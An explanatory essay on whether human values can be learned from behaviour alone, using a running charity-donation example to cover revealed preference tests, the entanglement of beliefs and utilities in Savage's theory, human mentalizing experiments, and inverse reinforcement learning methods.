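# Can human values be learned from behaviour alone?

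## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from what she does. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from what they buy, and everyone does something similar with friends and colleagues. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have tried to build machines that can learn what people want, in the hope that these machines will then help them get it. In all of these cases, it is uncertain whether a record of behaviour (anything an observer can record a person doing, including speech) is enough to determine what that person values, or whether the observer must add something that no record contains.

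Suppose a colleague asks Nora at work to give to a charity he is collecting for, and she gives 20 pounds.

If a woman gives 20 pounds to a charity when a colleague asks, her donation could have several explanations. She may care about the people the charity helps, or she may want the colleague to think she is generous. She may feel no warmth towards anyone but believe she has a duty to give when asked. She may be mistaken about the charity, thinking it funds a children's hospital when it funds something she would never support. Or she may not have chosen the amount, because the donation page had already filled in 20 pounds and she pressed the button without noticing.

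Defaults can change behaviour a great deal, even when people don't notice them. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed how new staff joined the pension savings plan. When employees had to sign up themselves, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after they started, even though at three of the companies staying out meant giving up large employer contributions. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. The new enrolment rule probably didn't make employees care twice as much about saving for retirement.

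### From the gift to a claim about value

An observer must take several steps to infer Nora's values from her gift, and can go wrong at any of them.

He begins with Nora's behaviour. She gave 20 pounds to this charity while the colleague stood there. Next he needs the situation as Nora sees it, which may differ from the situation as it is. This includes what she thought the charity does and whether she realised that she could give five pounds, or nothing. Then he needs a choice model, an assumed link between what a person wants and believes and what she does. On the strictest choice model, she always takes the option that best serves her wants, given her beliefs. On a looser one, she is more likely to take better options but can make mistakes. Only then can he work backwards to a motivational state, whatever it was in Nora that pushed her towards giving. Finally, he moves from that state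 to a claim about what is worth valuing.

What we can infer about Nora's values from her gift depends on how likely she thinks it is to help. Suppose she gives whenever the chance that her money helps someone, multiplied by the value she places on that help, exceeds 20 pounds. If she is trusting, she might put the chance at 90% and value the help at 30 pounds, which gives 27 pounds, so she gives. If she is sceptical and puts the chance at only 30%, but values the help at 90 pounds, the result is also 27 pounds and she makes the same gift, even though she cares three times as much about the recipients.

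Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out a philosophical argument against this view. Choosing between two sweets may require only a liking for one of them, but choosing a degree depends on what the student thinks it will lead to. Opponents of the economists' view argue that anyone who needs beliefs as well as choices to explain what a person does has already accepted that there is a mind behind the pattern.

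Economists who want to advise governments also face this last step. In the method Beshears and colleagues describe, the economist first fits a model of behaviour, including the sources of error, to data. He then adds normative axioms, which pick out the fitted quantities that count as the person's true interests. In their example, he estimates from the data how a consumer feels about risk and how steeply she discounts the future. He then respects her attitude to risk but overrules her impatience, following a rule that he supplies himself rather than infers from the data.

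### Preferences, desires, motives and values

Writers on the subject use several words for what lies behind an action, and the differences matter.

A preference is a person's comparison between options, as when Nora prefers giving 20 pounds to keeping it. A desire is wanting something, with or without a comparison. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that only a disposition to act is essential, while pleasant feelings and recurring thoughts tend to accompany it. Rival theories emphasise other features. The choice of theory affects how much an observer can hope to learn, because if desire is tied to action, it is tied to something the observer might record.

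A motive is the desire or reason that leads a person to act. Nora may sincerely want to help the recipients, but if she gave this time because the colleague was looking at her, that desire was not her motive.

A person's values are the things she treats as worth caring about, and they help explain her preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so even a complete and correct list of someone's preferences would be a poor substitute for her values. For example, a preference for giving over keeping could come from kindness, duty or vanity.

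Values also differ in whether they serve a further purpose. Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to treat its queen as more valuable than its knights, but it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. For the program, the queen has instrumental value, as a means to winning, and winning has final value, since it serves no further purpose. (Petersen uses "value" in a loose sense that can apply to a chess program.) Similarly, people want money for a holiday, the holiday in order to relax, and relaxation in order to feel good, and at about that point they have no further reason to give. Final value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value, the goodness a thing has in itself, but Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012) argues that the two ideas should be kept separate.

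An observer can mistake a means for an end. Someone who had watched only a few of AlphaZero's games might conclude that keeping its queen was one of its goals, and his predictions would be mostly right until it sacrificed the queen to win. Similarly, Nora may want to look generous for its own sake or because it could help her get promoted. If it's for the promotion, she may stop wanting to look generous once she gets it.

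### Three things an observer might be after

"Learning Nora's values" can mean learning to predict what she will do. The observer then needs her policy, the full rule that specifies how likely an agent is to take each action in every situation. A policy can be accurate in every detail without explaining why she acts as she does. For a fundraiser, it is enough to know that Nora gives whenever this colleague asks in person and never when he sends an email.

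Learning values from behaviour can also mean finding out what motivates a person. This is harder, because many different causes can lead to the same act. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to inferring preferences from choices because such preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, without distinguishing them.

Learning a person's values can also mean finding out what she endorses, or what she ought to value. An endorsed value is something a person judges, on reflection, to be worth wanting, whether or not she acts on it. Nora might admit to herself that she gave in order to look good, and be either content or uncomfortable with that. She might also be wrong to endorse what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a motivating reason, for which someone acts, from a normative reason, which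 counts in favour of acting. In its example, a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt minister's motivating reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

All three differ in a case from Beshears and colleagues. Some workers put their entire retirement savings into their own employer's shares, and a model that predicts this is a good model of their behaviour. One company's shares are far riskier than a diversified fund, but in surveys workers on average rate their employer's shares as the less risky of the two. Some of these savers may therefore want safety, even though their choice suggests a taste for risk. An adviser who cared about what they wanted would move their money out of the shares they chose.

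People, including engineers, easily go from predicting what someone will do to assuming they know what that person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many papers on recommender systems, the programs that pick what users see online, aim to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that those are the items they find most rewarding. Engineers can measure the likelihood of a click, but they need a further argument to show that the click reflects what the user finds rewarding.

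### Why ask a machine to do this

Engineers usually write down a machine's objectives, which is simpler than having it learn them from behaviour. They specify a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions to represent how much the agent wants them, and the machine then looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks this approach has no future outside the laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue whatever they did state. He claims, for example, that a social media algorithm told to maximise clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Petersen, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds that philosophers cannot agree on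 how to paraphrase "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in code.

Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty matters because the machine can reduce it by observing people. Suppose a machine manages Nora's giving and assigns equal probability to her caring about the recipients and her caring about looking generous. If it could never learn more, it could reasonably act on the average of the two. But if it can watch what she does, acting on the average ignores the chance to learn which is true, and it may do better to avoid anything drastic until it has learned more.

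It is hard to see how a machine could learn a *final* value at all. Petersen explains that a system needs some standard to correct a goal against, and that standard then looks like the real final goal. Bostrom proposes giving the machine one fixed goal that is described indirectly, such as realising the values that somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope. As the machine learns, it revises its estimate of what is in the envelope, but not the goal itself. "Do what Nora values" works in the same way, with her behaviour as evidence of what she values.

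Engineers can also train a machine to copy a person's behaviour without learning the person's values. They collect demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the person's situations and actions, and train the machine to act the same way. But the machine also copies the person's mistakes. A faithful copy of Nora leaves the 20 pounds in the box because she did. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* says that imitation can at best match human performance. That limit is probably a little too strict. A copy that always took Nora's most usual action would do slightly better than she does, because it would avoid her occasional slips, but it would still make every mistake she makes regularly.

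The essay calls the bolder plan ambitious value learning. The machine learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function (a scoring of outcomes, with the same role as a reward function) that captures what people care about, and then maximises it. A machine that succeeded could serve Nora's goals better than she does. The plan is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, given a model of how the agent chooses. Ambitious value learning requires much more than imitation, because the machine has to separate what Nora was trying to do from how well she did it.

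### Too little data, and questions that data cannot answer

Some of the observer's difficulties arise only because he has seen a single gift. Watching what Nora does with an anonymous collection box can help him check whether she gave to look generous. He can also see how much she gives when the page suggests five pounds, to check whether she noticed the default.

*What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data. Under this deliberately unrealistic assumption, an experimenter could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far, and record what she does. If her values still can't be inferred from her behaviour, the cause is not a shortage of data.

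Observing a person in simulations may fail to reveal her values because the experiment changes her. A reader commenting on the essay objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values, so her behaviour across the simulations would not reflect one consistent set. A possible repair is to start from the person as she is today, with her real memories intact, and add only new experiences. This helps but may not be enough. If Nora would adopt one set of ideals after hearing argument A first and another after hearing argument B first, the observer still has to decide which set to treat as hers.

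A simpler case involves no false memories. Suppose the charity later asks Nora for a larger sum. If she gives it, she loses 4 units of satisfaction at the time and gains 6 over the following month, and she counts anything that is not immediate at half its size. If the charity asks her in January to pledge for March, she weighs a loss of 2 against a gain of 3 and signs. If it asks her to pay on the spot, she weighs a loss of 4 against a gain of 3 and declines. The numbers come from an investment example by Beshears and colleagues.

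An observer with unlimited data could know all of this and predict both Nora's pledges and her refusals perfectly. In statistical terms, her policy would be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. But the observer would still have two rankings, one from her planning and one from her paying, and more observations would only confirm that she has both. Beshears and colleagues conclude that an economist in this position needs additional normative assumptions. Someone who takes the pledge as the sign of what Nora really values makes such an assumption, and so does someone who thinks pledges are easy to make and relies on the refusal instead.

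## What choices reveal about preferences and beliefs

Nora's pledges and refusals gave the observer two rankings instead of one. Economists can test whether a record of choices fits a single ranking using only prices and purchases, without asking people what they prefer. Paul Samuelson proposed the first version of this test in 1938. He reasoned that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

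### Testing choices against a single ranking

On Monday a shop charges 1 pound for a loaf and 2 pounds for a cheese. A woman buys one loaf and four cheeses for 9 pounds, although four loaves and one cheese would have cost 6. On Tuesday the shop swaps the prices, and she again buys more of the more expensive food. Her four loaves and one cheese cost 9 pounds, although Monday's basket would have cost 6.

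Her purchases violate Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who reveals a preference for basket A over basket B never reveals one for B over A. If she has a fixed ranking that puts one basket above the other, she chose against it on one of the two days.

An observer could still claim that she has a stable ranking by supposing that she doesn't care what she eats. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that every possible record of purchases fits a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. The theory therefore can't be tested until economists assume something about what people want. They usually make the mild assumption that more is better, or at least that some slightly different basket would always please the shopper more. This assumption doesn't come from the woman's purchases, but it implies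 that she wasn't indifferent, because she could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday and had 3 pounds left for extra food.

Choices can also be inconsistent as a group even when no two of them conflict. Suppose Nora picks a hospital over a shelter, the shelter over a library, and the library over the hospital. No ranking fits all three choices. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 excludes such cycles of any length.

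Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 what follows when a record of purchases passes this kind of test. A purchased basket is revealed preferred to another if the other cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. The record satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of each good will satisfy the axiom, because otherwise some basket would have to be better than itself. Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite record satisfies the axiom, some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains every purchase in it.

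An economist can check the axiom by looking for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility u(t), and a positive number λ(t) for what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

For the woman in the shop, the bracket is 6 − 9 = −3 both times. Monday's and Tuesday's baskets must therefore each have a lower utility than the other, which no assignment of utilities can satisfy.

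Now suppose a man has 6 pounds to spend each day and buys more of whichever food is cheaper: four loaves and one cheese on Monday, one loaf and four cheeses on Tuesday. On each day the other basket would have cost 9 pounds, which he didn't have. The bracket is now +3 both times. If we set both values of λ to 1, any two utilities within 3 of each other satisfy the inequalities. He may prefer Monday's basket, prefer Tuesday's, or be indifferent between them. His purchases are consistent, but they don't reveal which basket he would take if offered a choice between them.

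Passing the test shows that a person's choices *could* have come from a stable ranking, but not which ranking or whether she consulted one. A program that always spends half its money on bread and half on cheese would pass at any prices, because it buys exactly what a shopper would buy if her utility were the number of loaves times the number of cheeses.

More purchases at more varied prices narrow the range of rankings that fit the record. But some claims about the shopper can't be tested with any finite record of purchases. Afriat's utility function can always be concave, which means roughly that extra amounts add less and less. Dziewulski and colleagues therefore stress that if a record fits a shopper who always wants a little more of something, it also fits one with concave utility. An economist who says that the shopper's fifth cheese meant less to her than her first may well be right,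 but her purchases could not have shown that he was wrong.

Failing the test is also a matter of degree. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring a failure by the share of money a shopper would have to be wasting for her purchases to fit a ranking. For the woman who bought whichever basket was more expensive, the share is a third, since each day she spent 9 pounds when the basket she passed over cost 6. That is so much that most people would suspect another explanation, perhaps that she was shopping for two different households.

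### What counts as the same option

To call two choices inconsistent, the observer has to assume that the person faced the same options both times. The economist Amartya Sen thought this assumption undermined the idea of testing choices for consistency.

At the end of a dinner, a bowl with one apple in it reaches Nora, and she takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If her options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", she prefers nothing in the first case and an apple in the second. The only difference is a second apple that she would not have eaten. This breaks another standard condition of consistency, that an option someone picks from a long menu should still be her pick from a shorter menu that includes it. Yet her choices are not odd, because she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

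Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If Sen is right, the observer cannot test Nora's choices for consistency first and then infer her values from them, as he had hoped, because he needs to know some of her values before he can run the test.

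Such reversals can come from beliefs as well as from norms of good manners like Nora's. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may not want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them probably has a good cook, who can be trusted with a steak. The longer menu changes what he believes about the food, while his tastes stay the same.

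The natural reply to Sen is to describe the options more finely. Nora turned down the last apple, but she would have accepted an apple that left one for somebody else. These are different options, and she can prefer the second to taking nothing while preferring taking nothing to the first. The diner likewise chose between chicken and a steak from an unknown cook, and later between chicken and a steak from a good one. Under these descriptions, both people have ordinary, stable rankings.

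But the same redescription can make anyone's choices look consistent. The woman in the shop could be someone who likes cheese when cheese is expensive and bread when bread is expensive. "Four cheeses at 2 pounds each" and "four cheeses at 1 pound each" are then different options, so she never faced the same pair twice and her inconsistency disappears. If the observer can include every detail of the situation in the description of an option, no two choices are ever between the same options, and no record of choices can fail the test. He therefore learns nothing about a person from the fact that their record passes.

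A redescription is more useful if it leads to new predictions. If Nora declines the last apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should take the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen. The observer can check both. Suppose she also gives 20 pounds when her colleague asks in person and nothing when he emails. If she does this because she hates refusing people to their faces, she should also give to a stranger with a collecting tin, whereas saying that she likes giving 20 pounds to this man when he is standing there only repeats what she did.

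This answers part of Sen's objection. The economists' tests work well enough when everyone agrees on what the options are, as with bread and cheese in an ordinary shop. But the observer still has to use his own understanding of people to decide which differences between situations a person could sensibly care about. Someone who had never heard of manners might explain Nora's behaviour as a fear of empty bowls.

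### Why beliefs and values trade off

The diner's choice depended as much on his beliefs as on his tastes, and the same is true of almost any choice made under uncertainty. Nora can make the same gift whether she trusts that it would help the recipients or doubts it but cares far more about them.

Perhaps the observer only needs to see her choose more often. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti thought so in the 1920s and 1930s. To find out how probable someone thinks an event is, they proposed, look at the bets she would accept on it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a full theory. In his theory a person chooses between acts, and each act pays her something in every possible state of the world. She doesn't know which state is the real one. If her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she ranked each act f by

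the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is what the act pays in state s, u is the utility of that payment and p(s) is a probability. Savage also proved that only one set of probabilities fits her choices in this way. It looked as if he had found a way to read a person's beliefs from her behaviour, without asking her what she believed.

His proof assumes that u depends only on what Nora gets, not on the state in which she gets it. Suppose we drop this assumption and write u(s,x) for the value to her of payment x in state s. Suppose we also replace her probabilities p(s) with any others, p′(s), that also give every state some chance, and replace u(s,x) with u(s,x) × p(s)/p′(s). In every state, the new probability times the new utility equals the old probability times the old utility, so every act keeps the same total. Nora therefore makes exactly the same choices as before,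 and an observer who watched her choose between all possible acts would find no difference.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a numerical example that we can adapt to Nora. She is indifferent between winning 10 pounds if the charity meets its target and winning 10 pounds if it doesn't. She is also indifferent when the observer swaps any other pair of prizes between the two outcomes. On Savage's reading, she thinks the charity has a one-half chance of meeting its target. But she would make the same choices if she put the chance at one third and valued money twice as much when the target is met. She could easily value money more in that case, because a well-run charity would give her somewhere good to send her winnings.

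Some kinds of state-dependence show up in choice. Nora wants an umbrella more than sunglasses if it rains, and sunglasses more than an umbrella if it doesn't. Her order of preference changes with the state, which breaks one of Savage's axioms. But if money is simply worth twice as much to her in one state as in the other, her order of preference is the same in both, and her choices satisfy all the axioms. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, give the example of money having a different value in sickness than in health. They drop the axiom Savage used to order events by likelihood, and find that they can still represent a person's choices without probabilities by giving each state its own utilities.

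Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a pound will buy one euro if a certain event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. Nora is indifferent between a prize of 2 pounds if the event happens and a prize of 2 pounds if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a pound has the same value to her in either case concludes that she gives the event a probability of one half. An observer who assumes this of a euro sees her treat 2 euros if the event happens as equal to 1 euro if it doesn't, and concludes that she gives it a probability of one third. Both have applied Savage's method correctly, and none of her choices can show which assumption is right.

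The economist Edi Karni reaches the same conclusion. In a passage that Baccelli quotes, he describes the state-independence of utility as a convention that the axioms don't imply and that has no consequences for choice. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* he says that we can't test whether Savage's probabilities are what the person really believes. Savage's defenders can answer that the convention is simple and often plausible, since a pound is usually worth about the same to Nora whatever happens to the charity. That's a fair reason to adopt it, but it relies on a judgement about what Nora values, which the observer was supposed to learn from her choices.

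The two readings of Nora imply the same choices only until her beliefs change, and an adviser who had misread her would then predict her choice wrongly. Suppose an accountant convinces her that the charity has exactly a one-half chance of meeting its target. If she already believed that, she stays indifferent between the two bets. If she had put the chance at one third and valued money twice as much if the charity succeeded, she will now prefer to bet on success.

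### Attempts to separate the two

Nora's meeting with the accountant also suggests a way to tell the two readings of her apart. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler use the way a person revises her preferences, when she receives new information about which state is likely, to determine both her probabilities and her utilities. In Nora's case, the observer compares her bets before and after she meets the accountant. But he has to know that she now puts the chance of success at one half, and he can't learn that from her bets alone. If he knows only that the news tripled her odds of success, for example, then the odds triple under both readings, and the two still predict the same choices.

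Nora could also influence the outcome. Suppose she works for the charity at weekends, so that a bet on its success gives her a reason to work harder and a bet on its failure gives her a reason to stay at home. The chance of success now depends on which bet she holds. A rescaling of her values that fits her choices under one bet will generally not fit them under another, so the observer can rule out many false interpretations of her choices. Karni uses a similar idea in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, where people choose actions along with bets. From their choices he can identify the bets that leave a person equally well off whatever happens, and then derive a single set of probabilities.

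Baccelli disputes the view, common among specialists until recently, that influence of this kind is the only solution that uses choices alone. He considers people who don't hold a single probability for each event. Suppose Nora thinks the charity's chance of success lies somewhere between one third and two thirds, and she judges every bet by the least favourable figure in that range. For a bet that pays more on success she uses one third, and for a bet that pays more on failure she uses two thirds. We might try to reinterpret her as someone who values money twice as much if the charity succeeds. But when we scale the utilities so that the new probabilities behind the first bet add up to 1, those behind the second add up to only 0.8, so they aren't probabilities. This rules out the false reading even though Nora has no influence over the charity.

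This works only if any effect of the state on how much Nora values money is the same for every act, and Baccelli acknowledges that choices can't check this assumption either. He adds that the range from one third to two thirds may reflect Nora's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. If she instead fits the standard picture of a rational person, who maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities and has no influence over events, her choices still don't determine her beliefs. Strangely, the observer has a better chance of learning Nora's beliefs if she departs from that picture.

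In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many sets of probabilities fit a person's choices, and offer reasons from economic theory for calling one of them her subjective probabilities. This gives economists definite probabilities to work with, but they may not match what she believes.

### How people read beliefs and desires together

People routinely infer each other's beliefs and desires, and they seem to do it reasonably well. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studies how they do it.

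In one experiment, people watched short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. His campus has two parking spots for food trucks, and three trucks might turn up: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In the main example, the student can see the Korean truck from his office door, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. He would have had no reason to walk past the Korean truck if he liked Korean food best, and he would have stayed at the Lebanese truck if that was his favourite.

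The researchers wrote a computer model that makes inferences in a similar way. It starts with many combinations of beliefs and desires the student might have, all about equally probable. For each combination, it calculates what he would see from each point on his path, how he would revise his beliefs, and where he would walk next. It assumes noisy rationality, which means the probability of an action rises exponentially with how good it is, so he usually takes the best step but sometimes doesn't. Then it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that make his actual path likely.

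Sixteen participants at MIT rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the hidden spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's answers correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In one weaker model, Baker and colleagues assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In another, they assumed that walking took him no effort, and it fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. So leaving out the student's beliefs or the effort of walking also made the model's answers about his desires match the participants' ratings less closely.

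The researchers' last alternative model used only the direction in which the student moved, without modelling his mind, and had ten weights fitted to the ratings. It did worse than the full model on desires, at 0.62, but almost as well on beliefs, at 0.77. The full model is still more convincing, because the alternative's predictions fell mostly into two clumps and missed finer differences between scenarios. But the belief ratings alone give only modest support to the idea that people reason about minds as the full model does.

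A second experiment reversed the problem. The researchers told 176 people online which of three food carts a person preferred, but hid the carts from them. The participants had to work out which cart stood where from the person's path. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the three rival models. Once people know what someone wants, they can learn a good deal about what she has seen from her movements.

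Neither experiment shows that these readings of other people are correct. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no actual beliefs for viewers to get right or wrong, and the researchers measured how closely their model matched the viewers' judgments. They also left out five scenarios in which no rational student would have taken the path shown. They accept that people may expect others to be more rational than those others are. They suggest that we're probably good at interpreting simple behaviour like walking to lunch, which people plan well, and may interpret behaviour the same way in areas where people plan badly.

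The extra information comes from the model's assumptions. Each truck is assumed to be worth the same to the student whatever else is parked on campus, as in Savage's theory, and every step takes him a little effort. A student who likes Korean food best and wants a walk before lunch could take the same path. The model excludes this possibility, and most people watching wouldn't think of it either. They are probably right about most students, because they know something about students and lunch before the animation starts.

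Economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from long records of behaviour make similar assumptions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields and find that both assume people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Economists accept this assumption because it lets them predict what people would do under conditions nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has changed so little that past sales can't show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off and reduce emissions. If they had misjudged drivers' beliefs about, say, future running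 costs, they would have misjudged their desires too, and the forecast would be less accurate even if the model fitted past sales perfectly.

### When Nora is unsure of her own values

Nora may be uncertain about what matters as well as about the charity. Suppose she can't decide whether she owes anything to strangers in other countries, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Her gift is worth 40 if she does and nothing if she doesn't, so she values it at 20. Her sister, who has no such doubts, cares moderately about strangers abroad and also values the gift at 20. If their other views match too, the sisters will make the same donations at the same times.

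This is the same trade-off between belief and value, but here the belief is about values. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Nora and her sister. If a friend found a convincing answer to Nora's question, he should tell her, and she would then want to give either much more or nothing. The answer wouldn't change how much her sister wants to give, because her sister wasn't waiting for one.

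A patient observer can often tell the sisters apart, because they won't behave alike for long. Nora will read about the question and argue about it with friends, while her sister won't bother. The observer could also give each of them a good argument and see who changes her giving. These methods fail if Nora has stopped looking into the question and nobody has an argument that would persuade her. The mistake is then harmless for now, since an observer who treats the gift as worth 20 does just what Nora would do herself.

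That assumes Nora handles her doubts sensibly. Many people just act on whichever view seems more likely at the moment and ignore the other. If Nora thinks it 51% likely that she owes strangers nothing, and acts on that view every time, she will never give abroad. From her giving alone, the observer would conclude that she had no doubts.

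## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

People often act for the sake of something that comes later. A driver may take a slow side street to reach a fast road, and an observer who judged each turn separately might conclude that she likes slow side streets. To find out what she wants, the observer has to consider the whole journey. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for rewards that would explain all her choices.

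### A decision problem with the rewards missing

The observer first describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, listing the states she can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. He also needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

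Suppose that when the colleague asks for 20 pounds, Nora can either give or say "later". If she gives, the charity sends her a thank-you note. If she says "later", it sends her a reminder. Then the episode ends. Because it is so short, we can set γ to 1 and count later rewards in full.

The observer has to infer the reward r(s,a) for each action a in each state s from a record of what the person did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the usual data as a log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The observer normally assumes that the person knows where her actions lead.

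In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards are possible if the person always takes the best action. Write V(s) for the total reward she can expect from state s onwards if she carries on as observed. Her observed action a* is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative a,

r(s,a*) + γE[V(s′) | s,a*] ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(s′) | s,a],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states an action might lead to. In other words, she can't gain by changing one action and then carrying on as before. V is itself a sum of rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities, which computers solve easily. If Nora always gives, there is just one condition: giving and the thank-you note must together be worth at least as much as saying "later" and the reminder.

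A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these conditions, because both sides are then zero. Any behaviour is consistent with caring about nothing, just as any purchase is consistent with a shopper being indifferent between all baskets. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the conditions, preferring those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

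This excludes the zero reward, but it also assumes something about what people want. Rawat and Rust cite a 2007 result by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who showed that the rule matches the best guess of a Bayesian who expects, before seeing any data, that most rewards are zero. That expectation may suit a robot with one goal better than a person with many small likes and dislikes.

Real demonstrations are also inconsistent. Suppose Nora gives on 73 of the 100 occasions when someone asks her. If she always took the best action, she would sometimes give and sometimes refuse only if she were exactly indifferent between the two, and we could then infer nothing from how often she gave.

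### The maximum-entropy method

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced perfect choice with noisy rationality. In the now standard form of their method, the probability that the person takes action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), summing over all her actions b,

where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

Q(s,a) is the value of an action, including everything it leads to. V(s) is close to the value of the best action when that action is much better than the others, and higher when several actions are about equally good. The formula for π is a softmax. If giving is worth 1 more to Nora than saying "later", counting the emails that follow, she gives with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If it is worth 3 more, she gives 95% of the time.

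The noise in Nora's choices is useful to the observer. If she always took the better option, he would learn only that giving is worth more to her, but he can infer from her refusals how much more. He can measure that difference only in arbitrary units. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the size of the rewards and the amount of noise can't be separated. The observer would see the same pattern of choices whether Nora cared a great deal and chose erratically or cared a little and chose carefully.

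Ziebart and colleagues derived the softmax indirectly. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are things the observer can count, such as miles driven or left turns. Many policies would produce the same average counts as the person's own. They picked the one with the most entropy, meaning the most random one, reasoning that it assumes the least beyond the counts, and that policy is a softmax. Their 2008 version also included the randomness of the world in the entropy, which made people seem fonder of risk than they were. A 2010 version includes only the randomness in people's choices.

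To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and repeats three steps. It works backwards from the end of the episode to calculate V and Q, which give it a policy. It works forwards to calculate how much of each feature that policy would produce on average. Then it changes each weight in proportion to

(feature total in the demonstrations) − (feature total the model expects).

This difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so following it makes the demonstrations more probable under the model. Suppose the only feature is whether Nora gives. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 50 gifts in 100 requests, but she gave 73, so the computer raises the weight. At 0.5 the model predicts 62 gifts, still too few. At 1 it predicts 73, and the computer stops.

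Economists had reached the same formulas independently. In 1987 John Rust studied how a manager at a bus company decided when to replace the engines. In Rust's model the manager takes the best action given what he knows, rather than choosing at random, but he knows things the economist doesn't, such as a strange noise from one engine. Rust assumed that these unseen factors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and showed that the manager's choices then look like a softmax to an outside observer. Kang proves that, with matching units, Rust's model and the maximum-entropy model give every record the same probability, so an observer can't tell from the data which is true.

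The difference could still matter to Nora, who says "later" 27 times out of 100. If Rust's model is right, she had a good reason each time, perhaps that her rent was due, and an assistant that gave 20 pounds for her every time would be spending money she needed. If the softmax describes errors, some of those refusals were mistakes, and the assistant would be correcting them.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

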